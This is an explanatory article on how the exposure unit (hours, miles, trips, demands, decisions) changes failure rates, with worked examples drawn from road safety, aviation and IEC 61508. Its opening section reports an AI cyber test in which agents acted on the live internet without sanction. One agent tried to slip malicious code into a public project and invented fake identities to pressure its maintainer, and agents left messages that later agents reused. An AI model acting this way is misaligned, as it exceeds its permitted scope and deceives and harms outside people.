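# Units of exposure for failure rates: per hour, per mile, per episode and per decision

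## What a failure rate counts and what it is divided by

A failure rate is the number of failures expected from a system per unit of use. Engineers quote such rates for aircraft engines, cars and the shutdown systems of nuclear plants, and researchers now estimate them for robots and for software agents that run on large language models.

Every failure rate is a number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use during which those failures were counted. Someone has to define what counts as a failure. The exposure unit may be hours, miles, runs or decisions, and changing it can change the rate by several powers of ten even if the system stays the same.

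### One test, several rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The agents had access to the open internet, and some used it against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs, and the report lists 19 such actions in total.

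Of the 122 runs, 10 (8.2%) contained at least one unsanctioned action. There were 19 such actions in total, or 0.16 per run. Both figures are correct, though the second is nearly twice the first. Splitting the runs by model spreads the figures further apart. AISI reports the number of runs and actions for the two models that took unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine runs by its own model, Mythos 5, went out of bounds. The figures in the last row, for the remaining models, come from subtraction.

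| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 0.16 |

The pooled rate of 8.2% depends on how many of the runs came from each model. More runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others would have raised it, even with no change in any model's behavior.

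Converting these figures to an hourly rate would require the total running time, which cannbe worked out from the counts because runs of this kind have no standard length. On a different AISI test, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the July test, a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog shows a single attack lasting 34.5 hours. For illustration, if the 122 runs had averaged 10 hours each, the 19 actions would come to 0.016 per hour. If they had averaged 40 hours, the rate would be 0.004 per hour.

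The numerator also depends on what the analyst chooses to count. AISI cautions that the 19 cases were not separate incidents, since they clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mostly from one agent's sustained line of activity. Counting connected behaviours gives a handful of failures, and counting only real-world harm gives none, because the institute's investigation found no evidence that any resulted. Analysts should therefore define a failure before they start counting, including whether a second bad action in the same run is a second failure.

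A failure rate also depends on the conditions of the exposure. AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. AISI therefore declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. A run with the filters on is a different kind of exposure, even though it is also called a run.

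### Expected counts and the chance of at least one failure

The two columns of rates in the table measure different things. For Mythos 5, 0.40 is the expected number of unsanctioned actions in a run, while 21% is the estimated probability that a run contains at least one. Strictly speaking, a failure rate is the first kind of number, an expected count per unit of exposure, so unlike a probability it can exceed one.

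The failure rate equals the probability of failure when each unit of exposure can fail only once. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid in episodes, which are runs with a defined start and end. An episode scores 1 if the humanoid's head ever drops below a fixed height, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is both the failure rate per episode and the probability that an episode fails.

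Now take n exposures, each with the same probability p of failing, each independent of the others. A single exposure passes without failure with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p equals −p − p²/2 − …, which is close to −p when p is small. Hence (1 − p)^n, which equals exp(n ln(1 − p)), is close to exp(−np), and

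P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − exp(−np).

The product np is the expected number of failures. People often use it as if it were the probability of at least one, and for rare failures this does little damage. The trouble is that np counts a sequence with three failures three times, whereas the probability counts it once. Here is how the three quantities compare for p = 0.001:

| n | np | 1 − (1 − p)^n | 1 − exp(−np) | Excess of np over the exact probability |
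|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00996 | 0.00995 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0952 | 0.0952 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.3936 | 0.3935 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.6323 | 0.6321 | 58% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.9503 | 0.9502 | 216% |

When np is small, its relative error is about np/2, so it is a good approximation up to 0.1. By 0.5 it is a poor one, and above 1 it cannot be a probability.

The exponential form is accurate for every row of that table because p is always tiny. It is less accurate when p is large. If we take the 21% for Mythos 5 at face value, the exact formula gives a 69% chance of unsanctioned action in at least one of five more independent runs under the same conditions, while the exponential form gives 65%.

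Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If the 17 actions of Mythos 5 had occurred independently across its 43 runs, at 0.40 per run, about 33% of the runs, or 14, would have contained at least one, but only nine did. The actions were clustered, as one would expect if an agent that starts an attack tends to continue it. The runs were also not isolated from each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them.

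### The hazard rate

So far, we have treated each exposure as a single unit that either fails or does not. A run that lasts for hours can fail at any moment, so engineers use the hazard rate, which is the failure rate at a given moment if no failure has happened yet.

The hazard is the failure rate among runs that are still going. If 100 runs start together, 10 fail during the first hour, and 9 fail during the second, the hazard is one in ten in both hours, because only 90 runs were still going when the second hour began. Failures per hour dropped from 10 to 9 because fewer runs were left to fail, not because the runs became more reliable.

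When the hazard rate h is constant, the exponential formula is exact. If we divide a period of length t into n equal slices, a run that has survived so far fails in the next slice with probability close to ht/n. It survives the whole period with probability close to (1 − ht/n)^n, which tends to exp(−ht) as n grows, so the probability of failure by time t is 1 − exp(−ht). The mean time to failure, the average exposure before the first failure, is 1/h. With a hazard of 0.1 per hour, the mean is 10 hours, but 63% of runs have failed by then, because the few that last very long pull the mean up.

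In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) model crashes and deaths as a Bernoulli process, in which each mile driven has the same probability of failure, independently of every other mile. For the moments when a human driver takes over, they use point processes. The simplest of these is the Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant rate over continuous exposure. They use "failure rate" for the parameter of either kind of process. The Bernoulli and Poisson models are indistinguishable at a rate of one in a hundred million per mile, but they differ visibly at 0.4 per run, as with Mythos 5.

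They also acknowledge that the Bernoulli assumption may fail. Road conditions change, and developers update the software during testing, so the early and late miles may in effect belong to different vehicles. They keep the model partly because it is simple and partly because it allows comparison with earlier work, and they argue that it is an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

### What zero failures show

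Tests for catastrophic failures usually find none. Dividing zero by the exposure gives a rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate. It is more useful to calculate how high the true rate could be without making a record of no failures surprising.

The formula for at least one failure answers it. If each of n independent exposures fails with probability p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. Set that equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

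p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If n independent exposures produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, in whatever unit n counts. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. A thousand trips without a failure therefore bound the rate at about 0.3% per trip, but converting that to a bound per mile requires the length of the trips.

For the 44 clean runs in the July test, three divided by 44 gives an upper bound of 6.8% on the failure rate, and the exact expression gives 6.6%. That bound applies to the average over the five models, weighted by their runs. The bound for any one model is much looser, because if the models shared the runs equally, each had about nine, and nine clean runs are consistent with a failure probability as high as 28%. A model with a true failure rate of 21%, the same as Mythos 5's, would get through nine independent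 runs without a failure about one time in eight. If the runs were not fully independent, 44 of them carry less information than the formula assumes.

Testers sometimes quote a weaker requirement. Uesato and colleagues point out that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. This minimum is low, because a system that fails at exactly rate ε still has a 37% chance of completing 1/ε episodes without a failure. One of their trained humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 110,000 episodes would include no falls more than a third of the time. A test of 300,000, as many episodes as the agent had trained on, would still include none about 6.5% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall takes roughly 330,000 episodes.

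The same rule explains the much-quoted figure of 275 million miles for self-driving cars. American human drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million. According to a RAND Corporation analysis that Zhao and colleagues use as their benchmark, self-driving cars would have to drive that many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

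Zhao and colleagues explain that "95% confidence" here means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, a claim that would require a prior, or a view of the rate before testing began. The prior can matter a great deal. Under their conservative method, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million clean miles to reach that 95% probability, while one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. A prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a result within one mile of the RAND figure. The 3/n rule needs no prior, which makes it a good first calculation, but it also leaves out whatever was known about the system beforehand.

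### A delivery robot

One invented machine is enough to carry the arithmetic of exposure units. It is a small wheeled robot that delivers parcels along city pavements, and it has these properties:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 5 miles per hour |
| Decisions | 10 per second |
| Length of a trip | 30 minutes |
| Trips per robot | 10 per day |
| Fleet | 2,000 robots |
| Catastrophe rate | 10^-6 per operating hour |

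A decision is one choice of action by the robot's controller, such as a new steering angle. A catastrophe is a collision that kills or seriously injures someone. An operating hour is one hour of driving by one robot, so time at the depot does not count, and two robots driving at the same time for an hour add two operating hours. We first assume that the hazard rate is constant and that the robots fail independently.

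The catastrophe rate of one per million operating hours is an assumption, and it is hard to check. At that rate, the expected number of catastrophes in a million operating hours is one, and the probability of at least one is 63%. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need three million operating hours without a catastrophe to show from driving alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than assumed. The choice of hours as the first unit is arbitrary, and the same robot's rate would be a different number per mile, per trip or per decision.

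## Converting between hours, miles, trips and demands

One multiplication converts a failure rate from one exposure unit to another:

rate in the new unit = rate in the old unit × old units per new unit.

The delivery robot has a catastrophe rate of 10^-6 per operating hour. At 5 miles per hour, it takes 0.2 hours to travel a mile, so its rate per mile is 10^-6 × 0.2 = 2 × 10^-7. A trip takes half an hour, so its rate per trip is 10^-6 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-7. The rate per mile gives the same result, since a trip covers 2.5 miles and 2.5 × 2 × 10^-7 = 5 × 10^-7. It is easy to multiply by the speed by mistake instead of dividing by it, but the rate per mile must be smaller than the rate per hour because the robot travels a mile in less than an hour.

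The same conversions apply to test requirements. The three million failure-free hours that would support a rate of 10^-6 per hour amount to 15 million miles or 6 million trips.

When the speed varies, the failure rate per mile is the rate per hour multiplied by total hours and divided by total miles. Suppose the robot covers half its miles at 2 miles per hour, in crowds, and the other half at 8. The average of the two speeds is 5 miles per hour, but a mile takes (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.3125 hours on average, so the robot's overall speed is 3.2 miles per hour. A rate of 10^-6 per hour then becomes 3.1 × 10^-7 per mile, about 1.6 times the rate at a steady 5 miles per hour.

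### The assumption of proportional risk

Within a single record of use, failures per hour times hours per mile equals failures per mile, whatever caused the failures. But anyone who applies the converted rate to different use, such as faster robots or longer trips, assumes that expected failures are proportional to exposure, so that twice the miles bring twice the expected failures.

Suppose the operator doubles the robot's speed to 10 miles per hour. If risk is proportional to hours, the hourly rate stays at 10^-6 and the rate per mile halves to 10^-7. If risk is proportional to miles, the rate per mile stays at 2 × 10^-7 and the hourly rate doubles to 2 × 10^-6. Perhaps neither assumption holds, since a faster robot also hits people harder.

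Crash rates are useful only when the number of crashes is linear in exposure, according to work by Hauer from 1995 that Qin (2004) cites. That condition often fails. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Safety Performance Functions for Two-Lane Highways*, Qin, Ivan and colleagues cite research showing a nonlinear relationship between crashes and traffic volume, and conclude that a simple crash rate is unsuitable for comparing sites with different volumes. For example, if crashes grew with the 0.8th power of traffic, doubling the traffic would multiply crashes by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The crash rate per vehicle would fall by 13% with no change to the road.

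The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, counted 9,193 traffic deaths in the second quarter of 2019 and 9,164 in the same quarter of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), the rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. These figures imply that people drove about 24% fewer miles. If deaths had fallen in proportion to miles, there would have been about 7,000 in the second quarter of 2020.

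### The human driver's rate per hour

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the probability of a fatality at 10^-6 per hour of human driving. They propose a target for self-driving cars of 10^-9 per hour, a thousand times lower. They took that target from the standards for airbags and aircraft, not from the number of cars that would share the roads. They say that demonstrating it by driving would take 10^9 hours, or roughly 30 billion miles.

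Thirty billion miles in a billion hours is an average of 30 miles per hour, the assumed speed. At that speed, an hourly rate of 10^-6 is 10^-6/30 = 3.3 × 10^-8 per mile, or 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The official US rate was 1.17 in 2017 and 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier. So 10^-6 per hour is about three times too high for American drivers, if they average 30 miles per hour. It would match the 2017 rate per mile only if traffic had averaged 85 miles per hour.

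The official rate for 2017 converts to 3.5 × 10^-7 per hour, so the target of 10^-9 is about 350 times lower, rather than a thousand times. This does little harm to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument that road testing cannot establish such a low rate, because demonstrating a true thousandfold improvement would take even more miles. Reaching 95% confidence would also take more miles. Their 10^9 hours is one divided by the target, and the 3/n rule triples it to 3 × 10^9 hours, or 90 billion miles.

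They also warn that a developer could collect "low value" miles on empty roads, where other road users never challenge the car. A rate per mile is an average over roads of very different danger. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports 3,046 deaths on German roads in 2019, which was 4.0 per billion kilometres on all roads but only 1.1 on motorways. Those rates equal 0.64 and 0.18 per 100 million miles, compared with a US average of 1.11 that year. The gap between German motorways and all German roads was thus wider than the gap between Germany and the United States.

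The average can change while every road stays as dangerous as before. If motorways carried a third of the kilometres (a share chosen for illustration), the rate on the other roads must have been about 5.5 per billion kilometres to give an average of 4.0. Should drivers then move to the motorways until these carry half the kilometres, the average falls to 3.3. A safer method is to keep a separate rate for each kind of road and add up the expected failures:

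expected failures = r₁ × m₁ + r₂ × m₂ + …,

where r is the rate on one kind of road and m is the distance driven there. A car that developers tested only on motorways has no measured rate for the other terms in that sum.

The speed used in a conversion can also be uncertain. Gottschalk and colleagues start from at least 250 million kilometres per death and assume an average speed of 50 to 100 kilometres per hour, which gives 2.5 to 5 million hours. They then multiply the upper figure by a safety factor of ten, because many of the people killed did not cause the accident and one accident can kill several people. This gives a range of 2.5 to 50 million hours per fatal accident, which they then convert into camera frames. The speed accounts for a factor of two in that twentyfold range, and the safety factor accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

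### Flights and short drives

Risk is even less proportional to distance in flying than in driving. In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), Sivak and Flannagan cite a Boeing study of 7,071 airline deaths worldwide between 1991 and 2000. Of these deaths, 95% occurred during take-off, the climb after it, descent or landing. Long and short flights each have one take-off and one landing, so most of the risk does not grow with distance.

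They therefore calculate the risk for each nonstop flight. From 1992 to 2001, 433 passengers died on domestic flights of ten major US airlines. Dividing by 54,061,237 flights and by the average of 101.9 passengers per flight gives a risk of 78.6 × 10^-9 per passenger per flight. The September 11 attacks account for 232 of the deaths, which more than doubled the estimate for the decade. For driving, they calculate the risk per kilometre, counting only drivers on rural interstate highways, the safest roads, and get 4.4 × 10^-9.

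Dividing the risk of a nonstop flight by the risk of driving one kilometre gives 18 kilometres, the distance at which driving is as dangerous as the flight. Driving the length of an average flight, 1,157 kilometres, is about 65 times as risky as flying it.

If risk depends only on the number of flights, a rate per kilometre flown would misstate the risk of short and long flights. Spread over 1,157 kilometres, the risk of a flight is 6.8 × 10^-11 per kilometre. At that rate, a 300-kilometre flight would appear to carry a risk of 20 × 10^-9, about a quarter of the true figure, and a 5,000-kilometre flight a risk of 340 × 10^-9, more than four times the true figure.

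A formula with two terms does better:

expected failures per trip = a + b × distance,

where a is the fixed risk of starting and finishing, and b is the risk of each further kilometre. If the worldwide share of 95% also held for these airlines, a would be 75 × 10^-9 and b about 3.4 × 10^-12. The flight of 5,000 kilometres would then be only about 21% more dangerous than the flight of 300, although it is nearly 17 times as long.

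The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose half the risk of its 2.5-mile trip comes from leaving the depot and approaching the customer's door. The fixed part is then 2.5 × 10^-7 per trip, and each mile adds 10^-7. The simple conversion overestimates the catastrophe rate for a 5-mile trip, giving 10^-6 instead of 7.5 × 10^-7, and underestimates it for a one-mile trip, giving 2 × 10^-7 instead of 3.5 × 10^-7.

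Drivers who cover few miles tend to have more crashes per mile, a pattern known as low-mileage bias. In *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, Janke (1991) attributed it to the roads people use. Freeways have far fewer accidents per mile than other roads, and high-mileage drivers do much of their driving on them. She argued that, beyond a certain point, someone who drives half as many miles as another person should expect considerably more than half as many accidents.

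*Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* (Rolison and Moutari, 2017) cites a study in which low-mileage drivers had six times as many crashes per mile as high-mileage drivers. One explanation is that people with poor eyesight or mild cognitive impairment drive less. However, the cited study found higher rates among low-mileage drivers of every age, which impairment in old age cannot explain. Misreported mileage can also produce part of the pattern, because drivers who understate their distance are counted in the low-mileage group with an inflated rate per mile.

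Rolison and Moutari also calculated fatal crash risk in several units for the same American drivers, using deaths from 2002 to 2012. Here are their results for drivers aged 70 and over, relative to drivers of the same sex in their sixties:

| Exposure unit | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Minutes | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Miles | 1.73 | 2.08 |

The conversion rule accounts for the differences between the rows. Men in their sixties drove 10.19 miles per trip, and men of 70 and over drove 7.70. Multiplying the per-trip ratio by the ratio of these distances gives 1.30 × 10.19/7.70 = 1.72, which matches the per-mile ratio apart from rounding. The older men made almost as many trips, but their trips were shorter and slower, at about 27 miles per hour compared with 32.

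Rolison and Moutari propose a combined measure, risk-exposure density, which is minutes per mile multiplied by the number of trips. Slow, short trips suggest city driving, so the measure is meant to be high for people who spend much of their time on dangerous roads. By this measure, the excess risk of the older men shrinks to 1.09. But density is an odd measure of exposure, because it stays the same if a driver doubles the length of every trip at the same speed, as though the extra miles carried no risk. It may be a useful sign of where people drive, but records of crashes and miles on each type of road would account for road type more directly.

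### Functions that wait for a demand

Many safety systems are idle most of the time. A shutdown valve may sit still for years until the pressure rises, so hours are a poor measure of how often it has to work. The exposure unit for such a system is the demand, an event that requires it to act.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses both demands and hours. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the standard divides safety functions into three modes of operation. In low-demand mode, demands come no more than about once a year. In high-demand mode they come more often, and in continuous mode the function runs all the time as part of normal operation. The emergency shutdown of a plant is a typical low-demand function, while a railway signalling system that controls a switch's position works in continuous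 mode.

For low demand, the measure is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). A broken shutdown valve does no harm until someone needs it, so what matters is the chance that it is broken at that moment. For high demand and continuous use, the standard counts the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH), since any failure may lead straight to an accident. Each measure has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest:

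| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower limits for level 4 are limits on what anyone may claim, not on how safe a system may be. Under the standard, no one may claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours. The target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose for self-driving cars equals the second limit.

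The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 in every row. A year has 8,760 hours, so at one demand a year, a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand gives 1.1 × 10^-8 failures per hour. The columns therefore describe nearly the same level of risk at one demand a year, where the standard divides low demand from high. The levels of risk differ more as the demand rate moves away from one a year.

To get from demands to hours, multiply:

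hazardous events per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand.

The same conversion rule applies when the old unit is demands. Suppose someone steps in front of the delivery robot once per operating hour, every failure to brake causes a catastrophe, and the robot's catastrophes all happen this way. Then a catastrophe rate of 10^-6 per hour means a failure probability of 10^-6 per demand. On a busier street with ten such demands an hour, the same robot would have a catastrophe rate of 10^-5 per hour.

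### More failures than faults

The multiplication can go badly wrong when the failures come from hidden faults. Imagine a brake that develops such a fault at a rate λ of 10^-6 per hour. Engineers test it once a year, find any fault and repair it. The probability that the brake is faulty t hours after a test is 1 − exp(−λt), or about λt. This rises from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, where τ is the time between tests. Its average is

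PFD ≈ λτ/2 = 10^-6 × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.0044.

With one demand a year, the product is 0.0044 hazardous events a year, which is reasonable because a fault is about equally likely to appear before or after the demand. With one demand an hour, the product is 0.0044 events per hour, or 38 a year, even though the brake develops a new fault only about once in 114 years.

The figure of 0.0044 assumes that a fault stays hidden until the yearly test. When demands come every hour, the next demand exposes the fault, usually by causing an accident. If someone then repairs the brake or takes it out of service, each fault causes at most one hazardous event, so the rate of these events cannot exceed the fault rate of 10^-6 per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule that the frequency of hazardous events for a high-demand function is at most the PFH.

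A small model shows how the cap takes hold. Let demands arrive at random at a constant rate δ. A fault that appears u hours before the next test causes an event only if at least one demand arrives in that time, which has probability 1 − exp(−δu). Averaging over all values of u from 0 to τ gives

hazardous events per hour = λ × [1 − (1 − exp(−δτ))/(δτ)].

For the brake with yearly tests, this compares with the simple product as follows:

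| Demands | Simple product, per hour | With repair after the first failure, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 5.0 × 10^-8 | 4.8 × 10^-8 |
| One a year | 5.0 × 10^-7 | 3.7 × 10^-7 |
| One a month | 6.0 × 10^-6 | 9.2 × 10^-7 |
| One an hour | 4.4 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |

The simple product reaches the cap when δ × λτ/2 = λ, or at two demands per test interval. According to Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 also put a function in high-demand mode if demands came more than twice as often as tests, which is the same threshold. The current threshold of one demand a year does not depend on the test interval.

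This affects real designs, because the process-industry version of the standard allows either measure in high-demand mode and gives no advice on choosing. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a safety valve that must open when the pressure in a gas-flaring system gets too high. With two demands a year, the valve may fail on at most 0.5% of them, which requires a test every 2,439 hours. With 20 demands a year, the limit drops to 0.05% and the interval to 244 hours, and the required safety integrity level rises from 2 to 3. If the tolerable accident rate were ten times stricter, the valve would need a test every day. They call testing this often unrealistic, partly because it would wear out the equipment.

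The PFH of the same valve and its sensors is 4.1 × 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour, or 0.036 a year, at any demand rate. The requirement allows 0.01 a year, so the design does not meet it. More frequent testing would not change this result because the PFH formula contains no test interval. PFH is therefore too strict when tests are more frequent than demands and catch many faults before a demand occurs. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. He derives a failure probability that depends on the demand rate and treats each demand as a test, and recommends it for both modes. Under his proposal, PFH would be used mainly for functions in continuous use.

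### Failures that the input triggers

The cap depends on faults that appear over time and on someone repairing them. A learned component, such as the delivery robot's neural network for recognising pedestrians, can fail without any new fault. It may have had a weakness since training, and it fails when an input exposes that weakness, such as a person in a dark coat against a dark wall.

IEC 61508 covers such failures in a note to its definition of PFD. The note separates hidden faults, which build up over time, from "genuine on demand failures", which the demands themselves cause. The second kind depends only on the number of demands, so the simple product of PFD and demand rate is correct, and the cap set by the rate of new faults does not apply. If a network fails on 0.44% of demands, independently each time, and meets one demand an hour, it will fail about 38 times a year. Its mean time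 to failure is 228 hours, compared with about a million hours for the brake with the same PFD under yearly testing.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* goes further and argues that the two probabilities are different quantities. Ordinary software that fails on a particular input fails on it every time, and the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. The software stays available but gives a wrong response. Since the standard defines PFD as unavailability, software that restarts between demands would have a PFD of zero however often it failed. On this reading, a measured failure probability per demand is not properly comparable with the left-hand column of the levels table.

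That conclusion follows the definition closely, but it is hard to reconcile with the standard's own note that both kinds of failure contribute to PFD. The disagreement matters more for certification than for the arithmetic, because under either reading the failure probability per demand, multiplied by the hourly demand rate, gives the expected number of failures per hour. The argument's condition that software restarts between demands matters more for learned agents, since an agent with memory can carry an error from one demand into the next.

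Repair could still limit the failures of a learned component. An operator might withdraw the robot after its first accident, which would cap the number of failures at one but would not delay that accident. Restarting the robot would leave the network unchanged. Retraining might remove the weakness, but it produces a different network, which may have new weaknesses and whose failure rate is again unknown.

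A real robot has both kinds of failure, so an operator who knows only its total hourly rate on one street cannot predict the rate on a street with a different frequency of demands. Suppose hidden brake faults contribute 10^-7 per hour to the robot's catastrophe rate, and the network fails to recognise a pedestrian with probability 9 × 10^-7 per demand. At one demand an hour, the total is 10^-6 per hour. At ten demands an hour, the brake faults still contribute 10^-7, but the network contributes 9 × 10^-6, for a total of 9.1 × 10^-6 per hour. At one demand every ten hours, the total is 1.9 × 10^-7 per hour.

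## Rates per decision, per frame and per action

The delivery robot's controller chooses an action ten times a second, whether or not anyone is in the way. An operating hour contains 36,000 decisions, so a catastrophe rate of 10^-6 per hour equals about 2.8 × 10^-11 per decision.

Suppose engineers double the control frequency to 20 decisions per second, but the robot drives exactly as before because the controller makes each choice twice. The robot still causes one catastrophe per million hours, so pedestrians are no safer, but the rate per decision halves to 1.4 × 10^-11.

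*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) converts in the other direction, from a failure rate per hour to a failure probability per input. If software processes K inputs per hour and fails on each with the same small probability p, its failure rate is about Kp per hour. To achieve a rate of 10^-9 per hour, a program that processes one input a minute needs a p of 1.67 × 10^-11. Control software commonly runs at 10 to 100 cycles per second, and at 100 cycles per second it would need a p of 2.8 × 10^-15. The slow program fails almost as often per input as the delivery robot does per decision, but its failure rate per hour is a thousand times lower.

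Changing K in this formula while keeping p fixed gives the right rate if every decision carries its own separate chance of a catastrophe. For the robot at 20 decisions per second, the hourly rate would then double to 2 × 10^-6. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) study faults of this kind, where each action of a neural-network controller has a fixed probability of, for example, not executing or executing twice. They bound the probability that the system reaches a failure state within k time steps. A bound for 100 steps covers 10 seconds at ten steps per second but only 5 seconds at 20, so converting it to hours requires the step length. Even with such faults, doubling the frequency need not double the risk, because each missed action lasts half as long.

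### Why successive decisions fail together

The robot moves about 22 centimetres between decisions, so its camera captures almost the same scene each time. If its network fails to detect a pedestrian in one image, it will probably fail again in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) lists several reasons for such runs of failures. Inputs can stay among the values that trigger a fault, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into turbulence.

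Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, tested two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, both with known faults. When he drew every input at random, the gaps between failures fitted a constant probability of failure per cycle. He then changed the inputs in small random steps, which is closer to how a reactor behaves. The overall share of failing cycles hardly changed, but the failures bunched together, and the longer a program had run since its last failure, the less likely it was to fail on the next cycle.

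Bishop mapped the inputs that triggered each fault and found that all 30 faults he analysed filled connected regions of the input space. An input that drifts into such a region takes several steps to leave it. If the input moves steadily along the same path, halving the step length doubles the number of cycles the program spends both inside and outside the region. Bishop concedes that the programs were simple and that many of the faults were larger than those likely to survive into operation.

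When a robot's control frequency doubles from 10 to 20 decisions per second, the number of collisions per decision halves, but the share of wrong decisions stays the same. If the robot overlooks a pedestrian for half a second and hits them, it makes five wrong decisions at the old frequency and ten at the new one, but there is only one collision in either case.

Assuming independence can also make a system look far too safe. Salako and Zhao use a model in which an execution fails with overall probability x, but with probability r if the one before it failed. A burst of failures then starts with probability x(1 − r) per execution and lasts 1/(1 − r) executions on average. Suppose the robot's network misses a visible pedestrian in 0.1% of images, and the robot hits the pedestrian only after five misses in a row:

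- If the misses are independent, five given images are all misses with probability 0.001^5 = 10^-15.
- If r is 0.8, a burst that will reach five misses starts with probability 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.8^4, or about 8 × 10^-5 per image.

The network has the same error rate per image in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of about 80 billion.

A physical system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues therefore define failure over successive iterations of control software, rather than single ones, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support this approach. When a simulated car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until it was detected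 in about 75% of them. The length of the longest gap in detection affected collisions much more.

### From metres to test frames

For a self-driving car, the smallest convenient unit is often the camera frame. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how many labelled frames a developer would need to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They start from at least 250 million kilometres per death on German roads and adjust the number in five steps:

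| Step | Range | Frames, low | Frames, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres per fatal accident | 2.5 × 10^11 to 2.5 × 10^12 | – | – | Accident statistics; the factor of ten between the ends is ad hoc |
| Metres per frame | 10 to 1 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^12 | Ad hoc |
| Multiplier for statistical confidence | 2.99 to 9.21 | 7.5 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^13 | Formula, at 95% and 99.99% confidence |
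| Multiplier for extra safety | 10 to 100 | 7.5 × 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^15 | Ad hoc |
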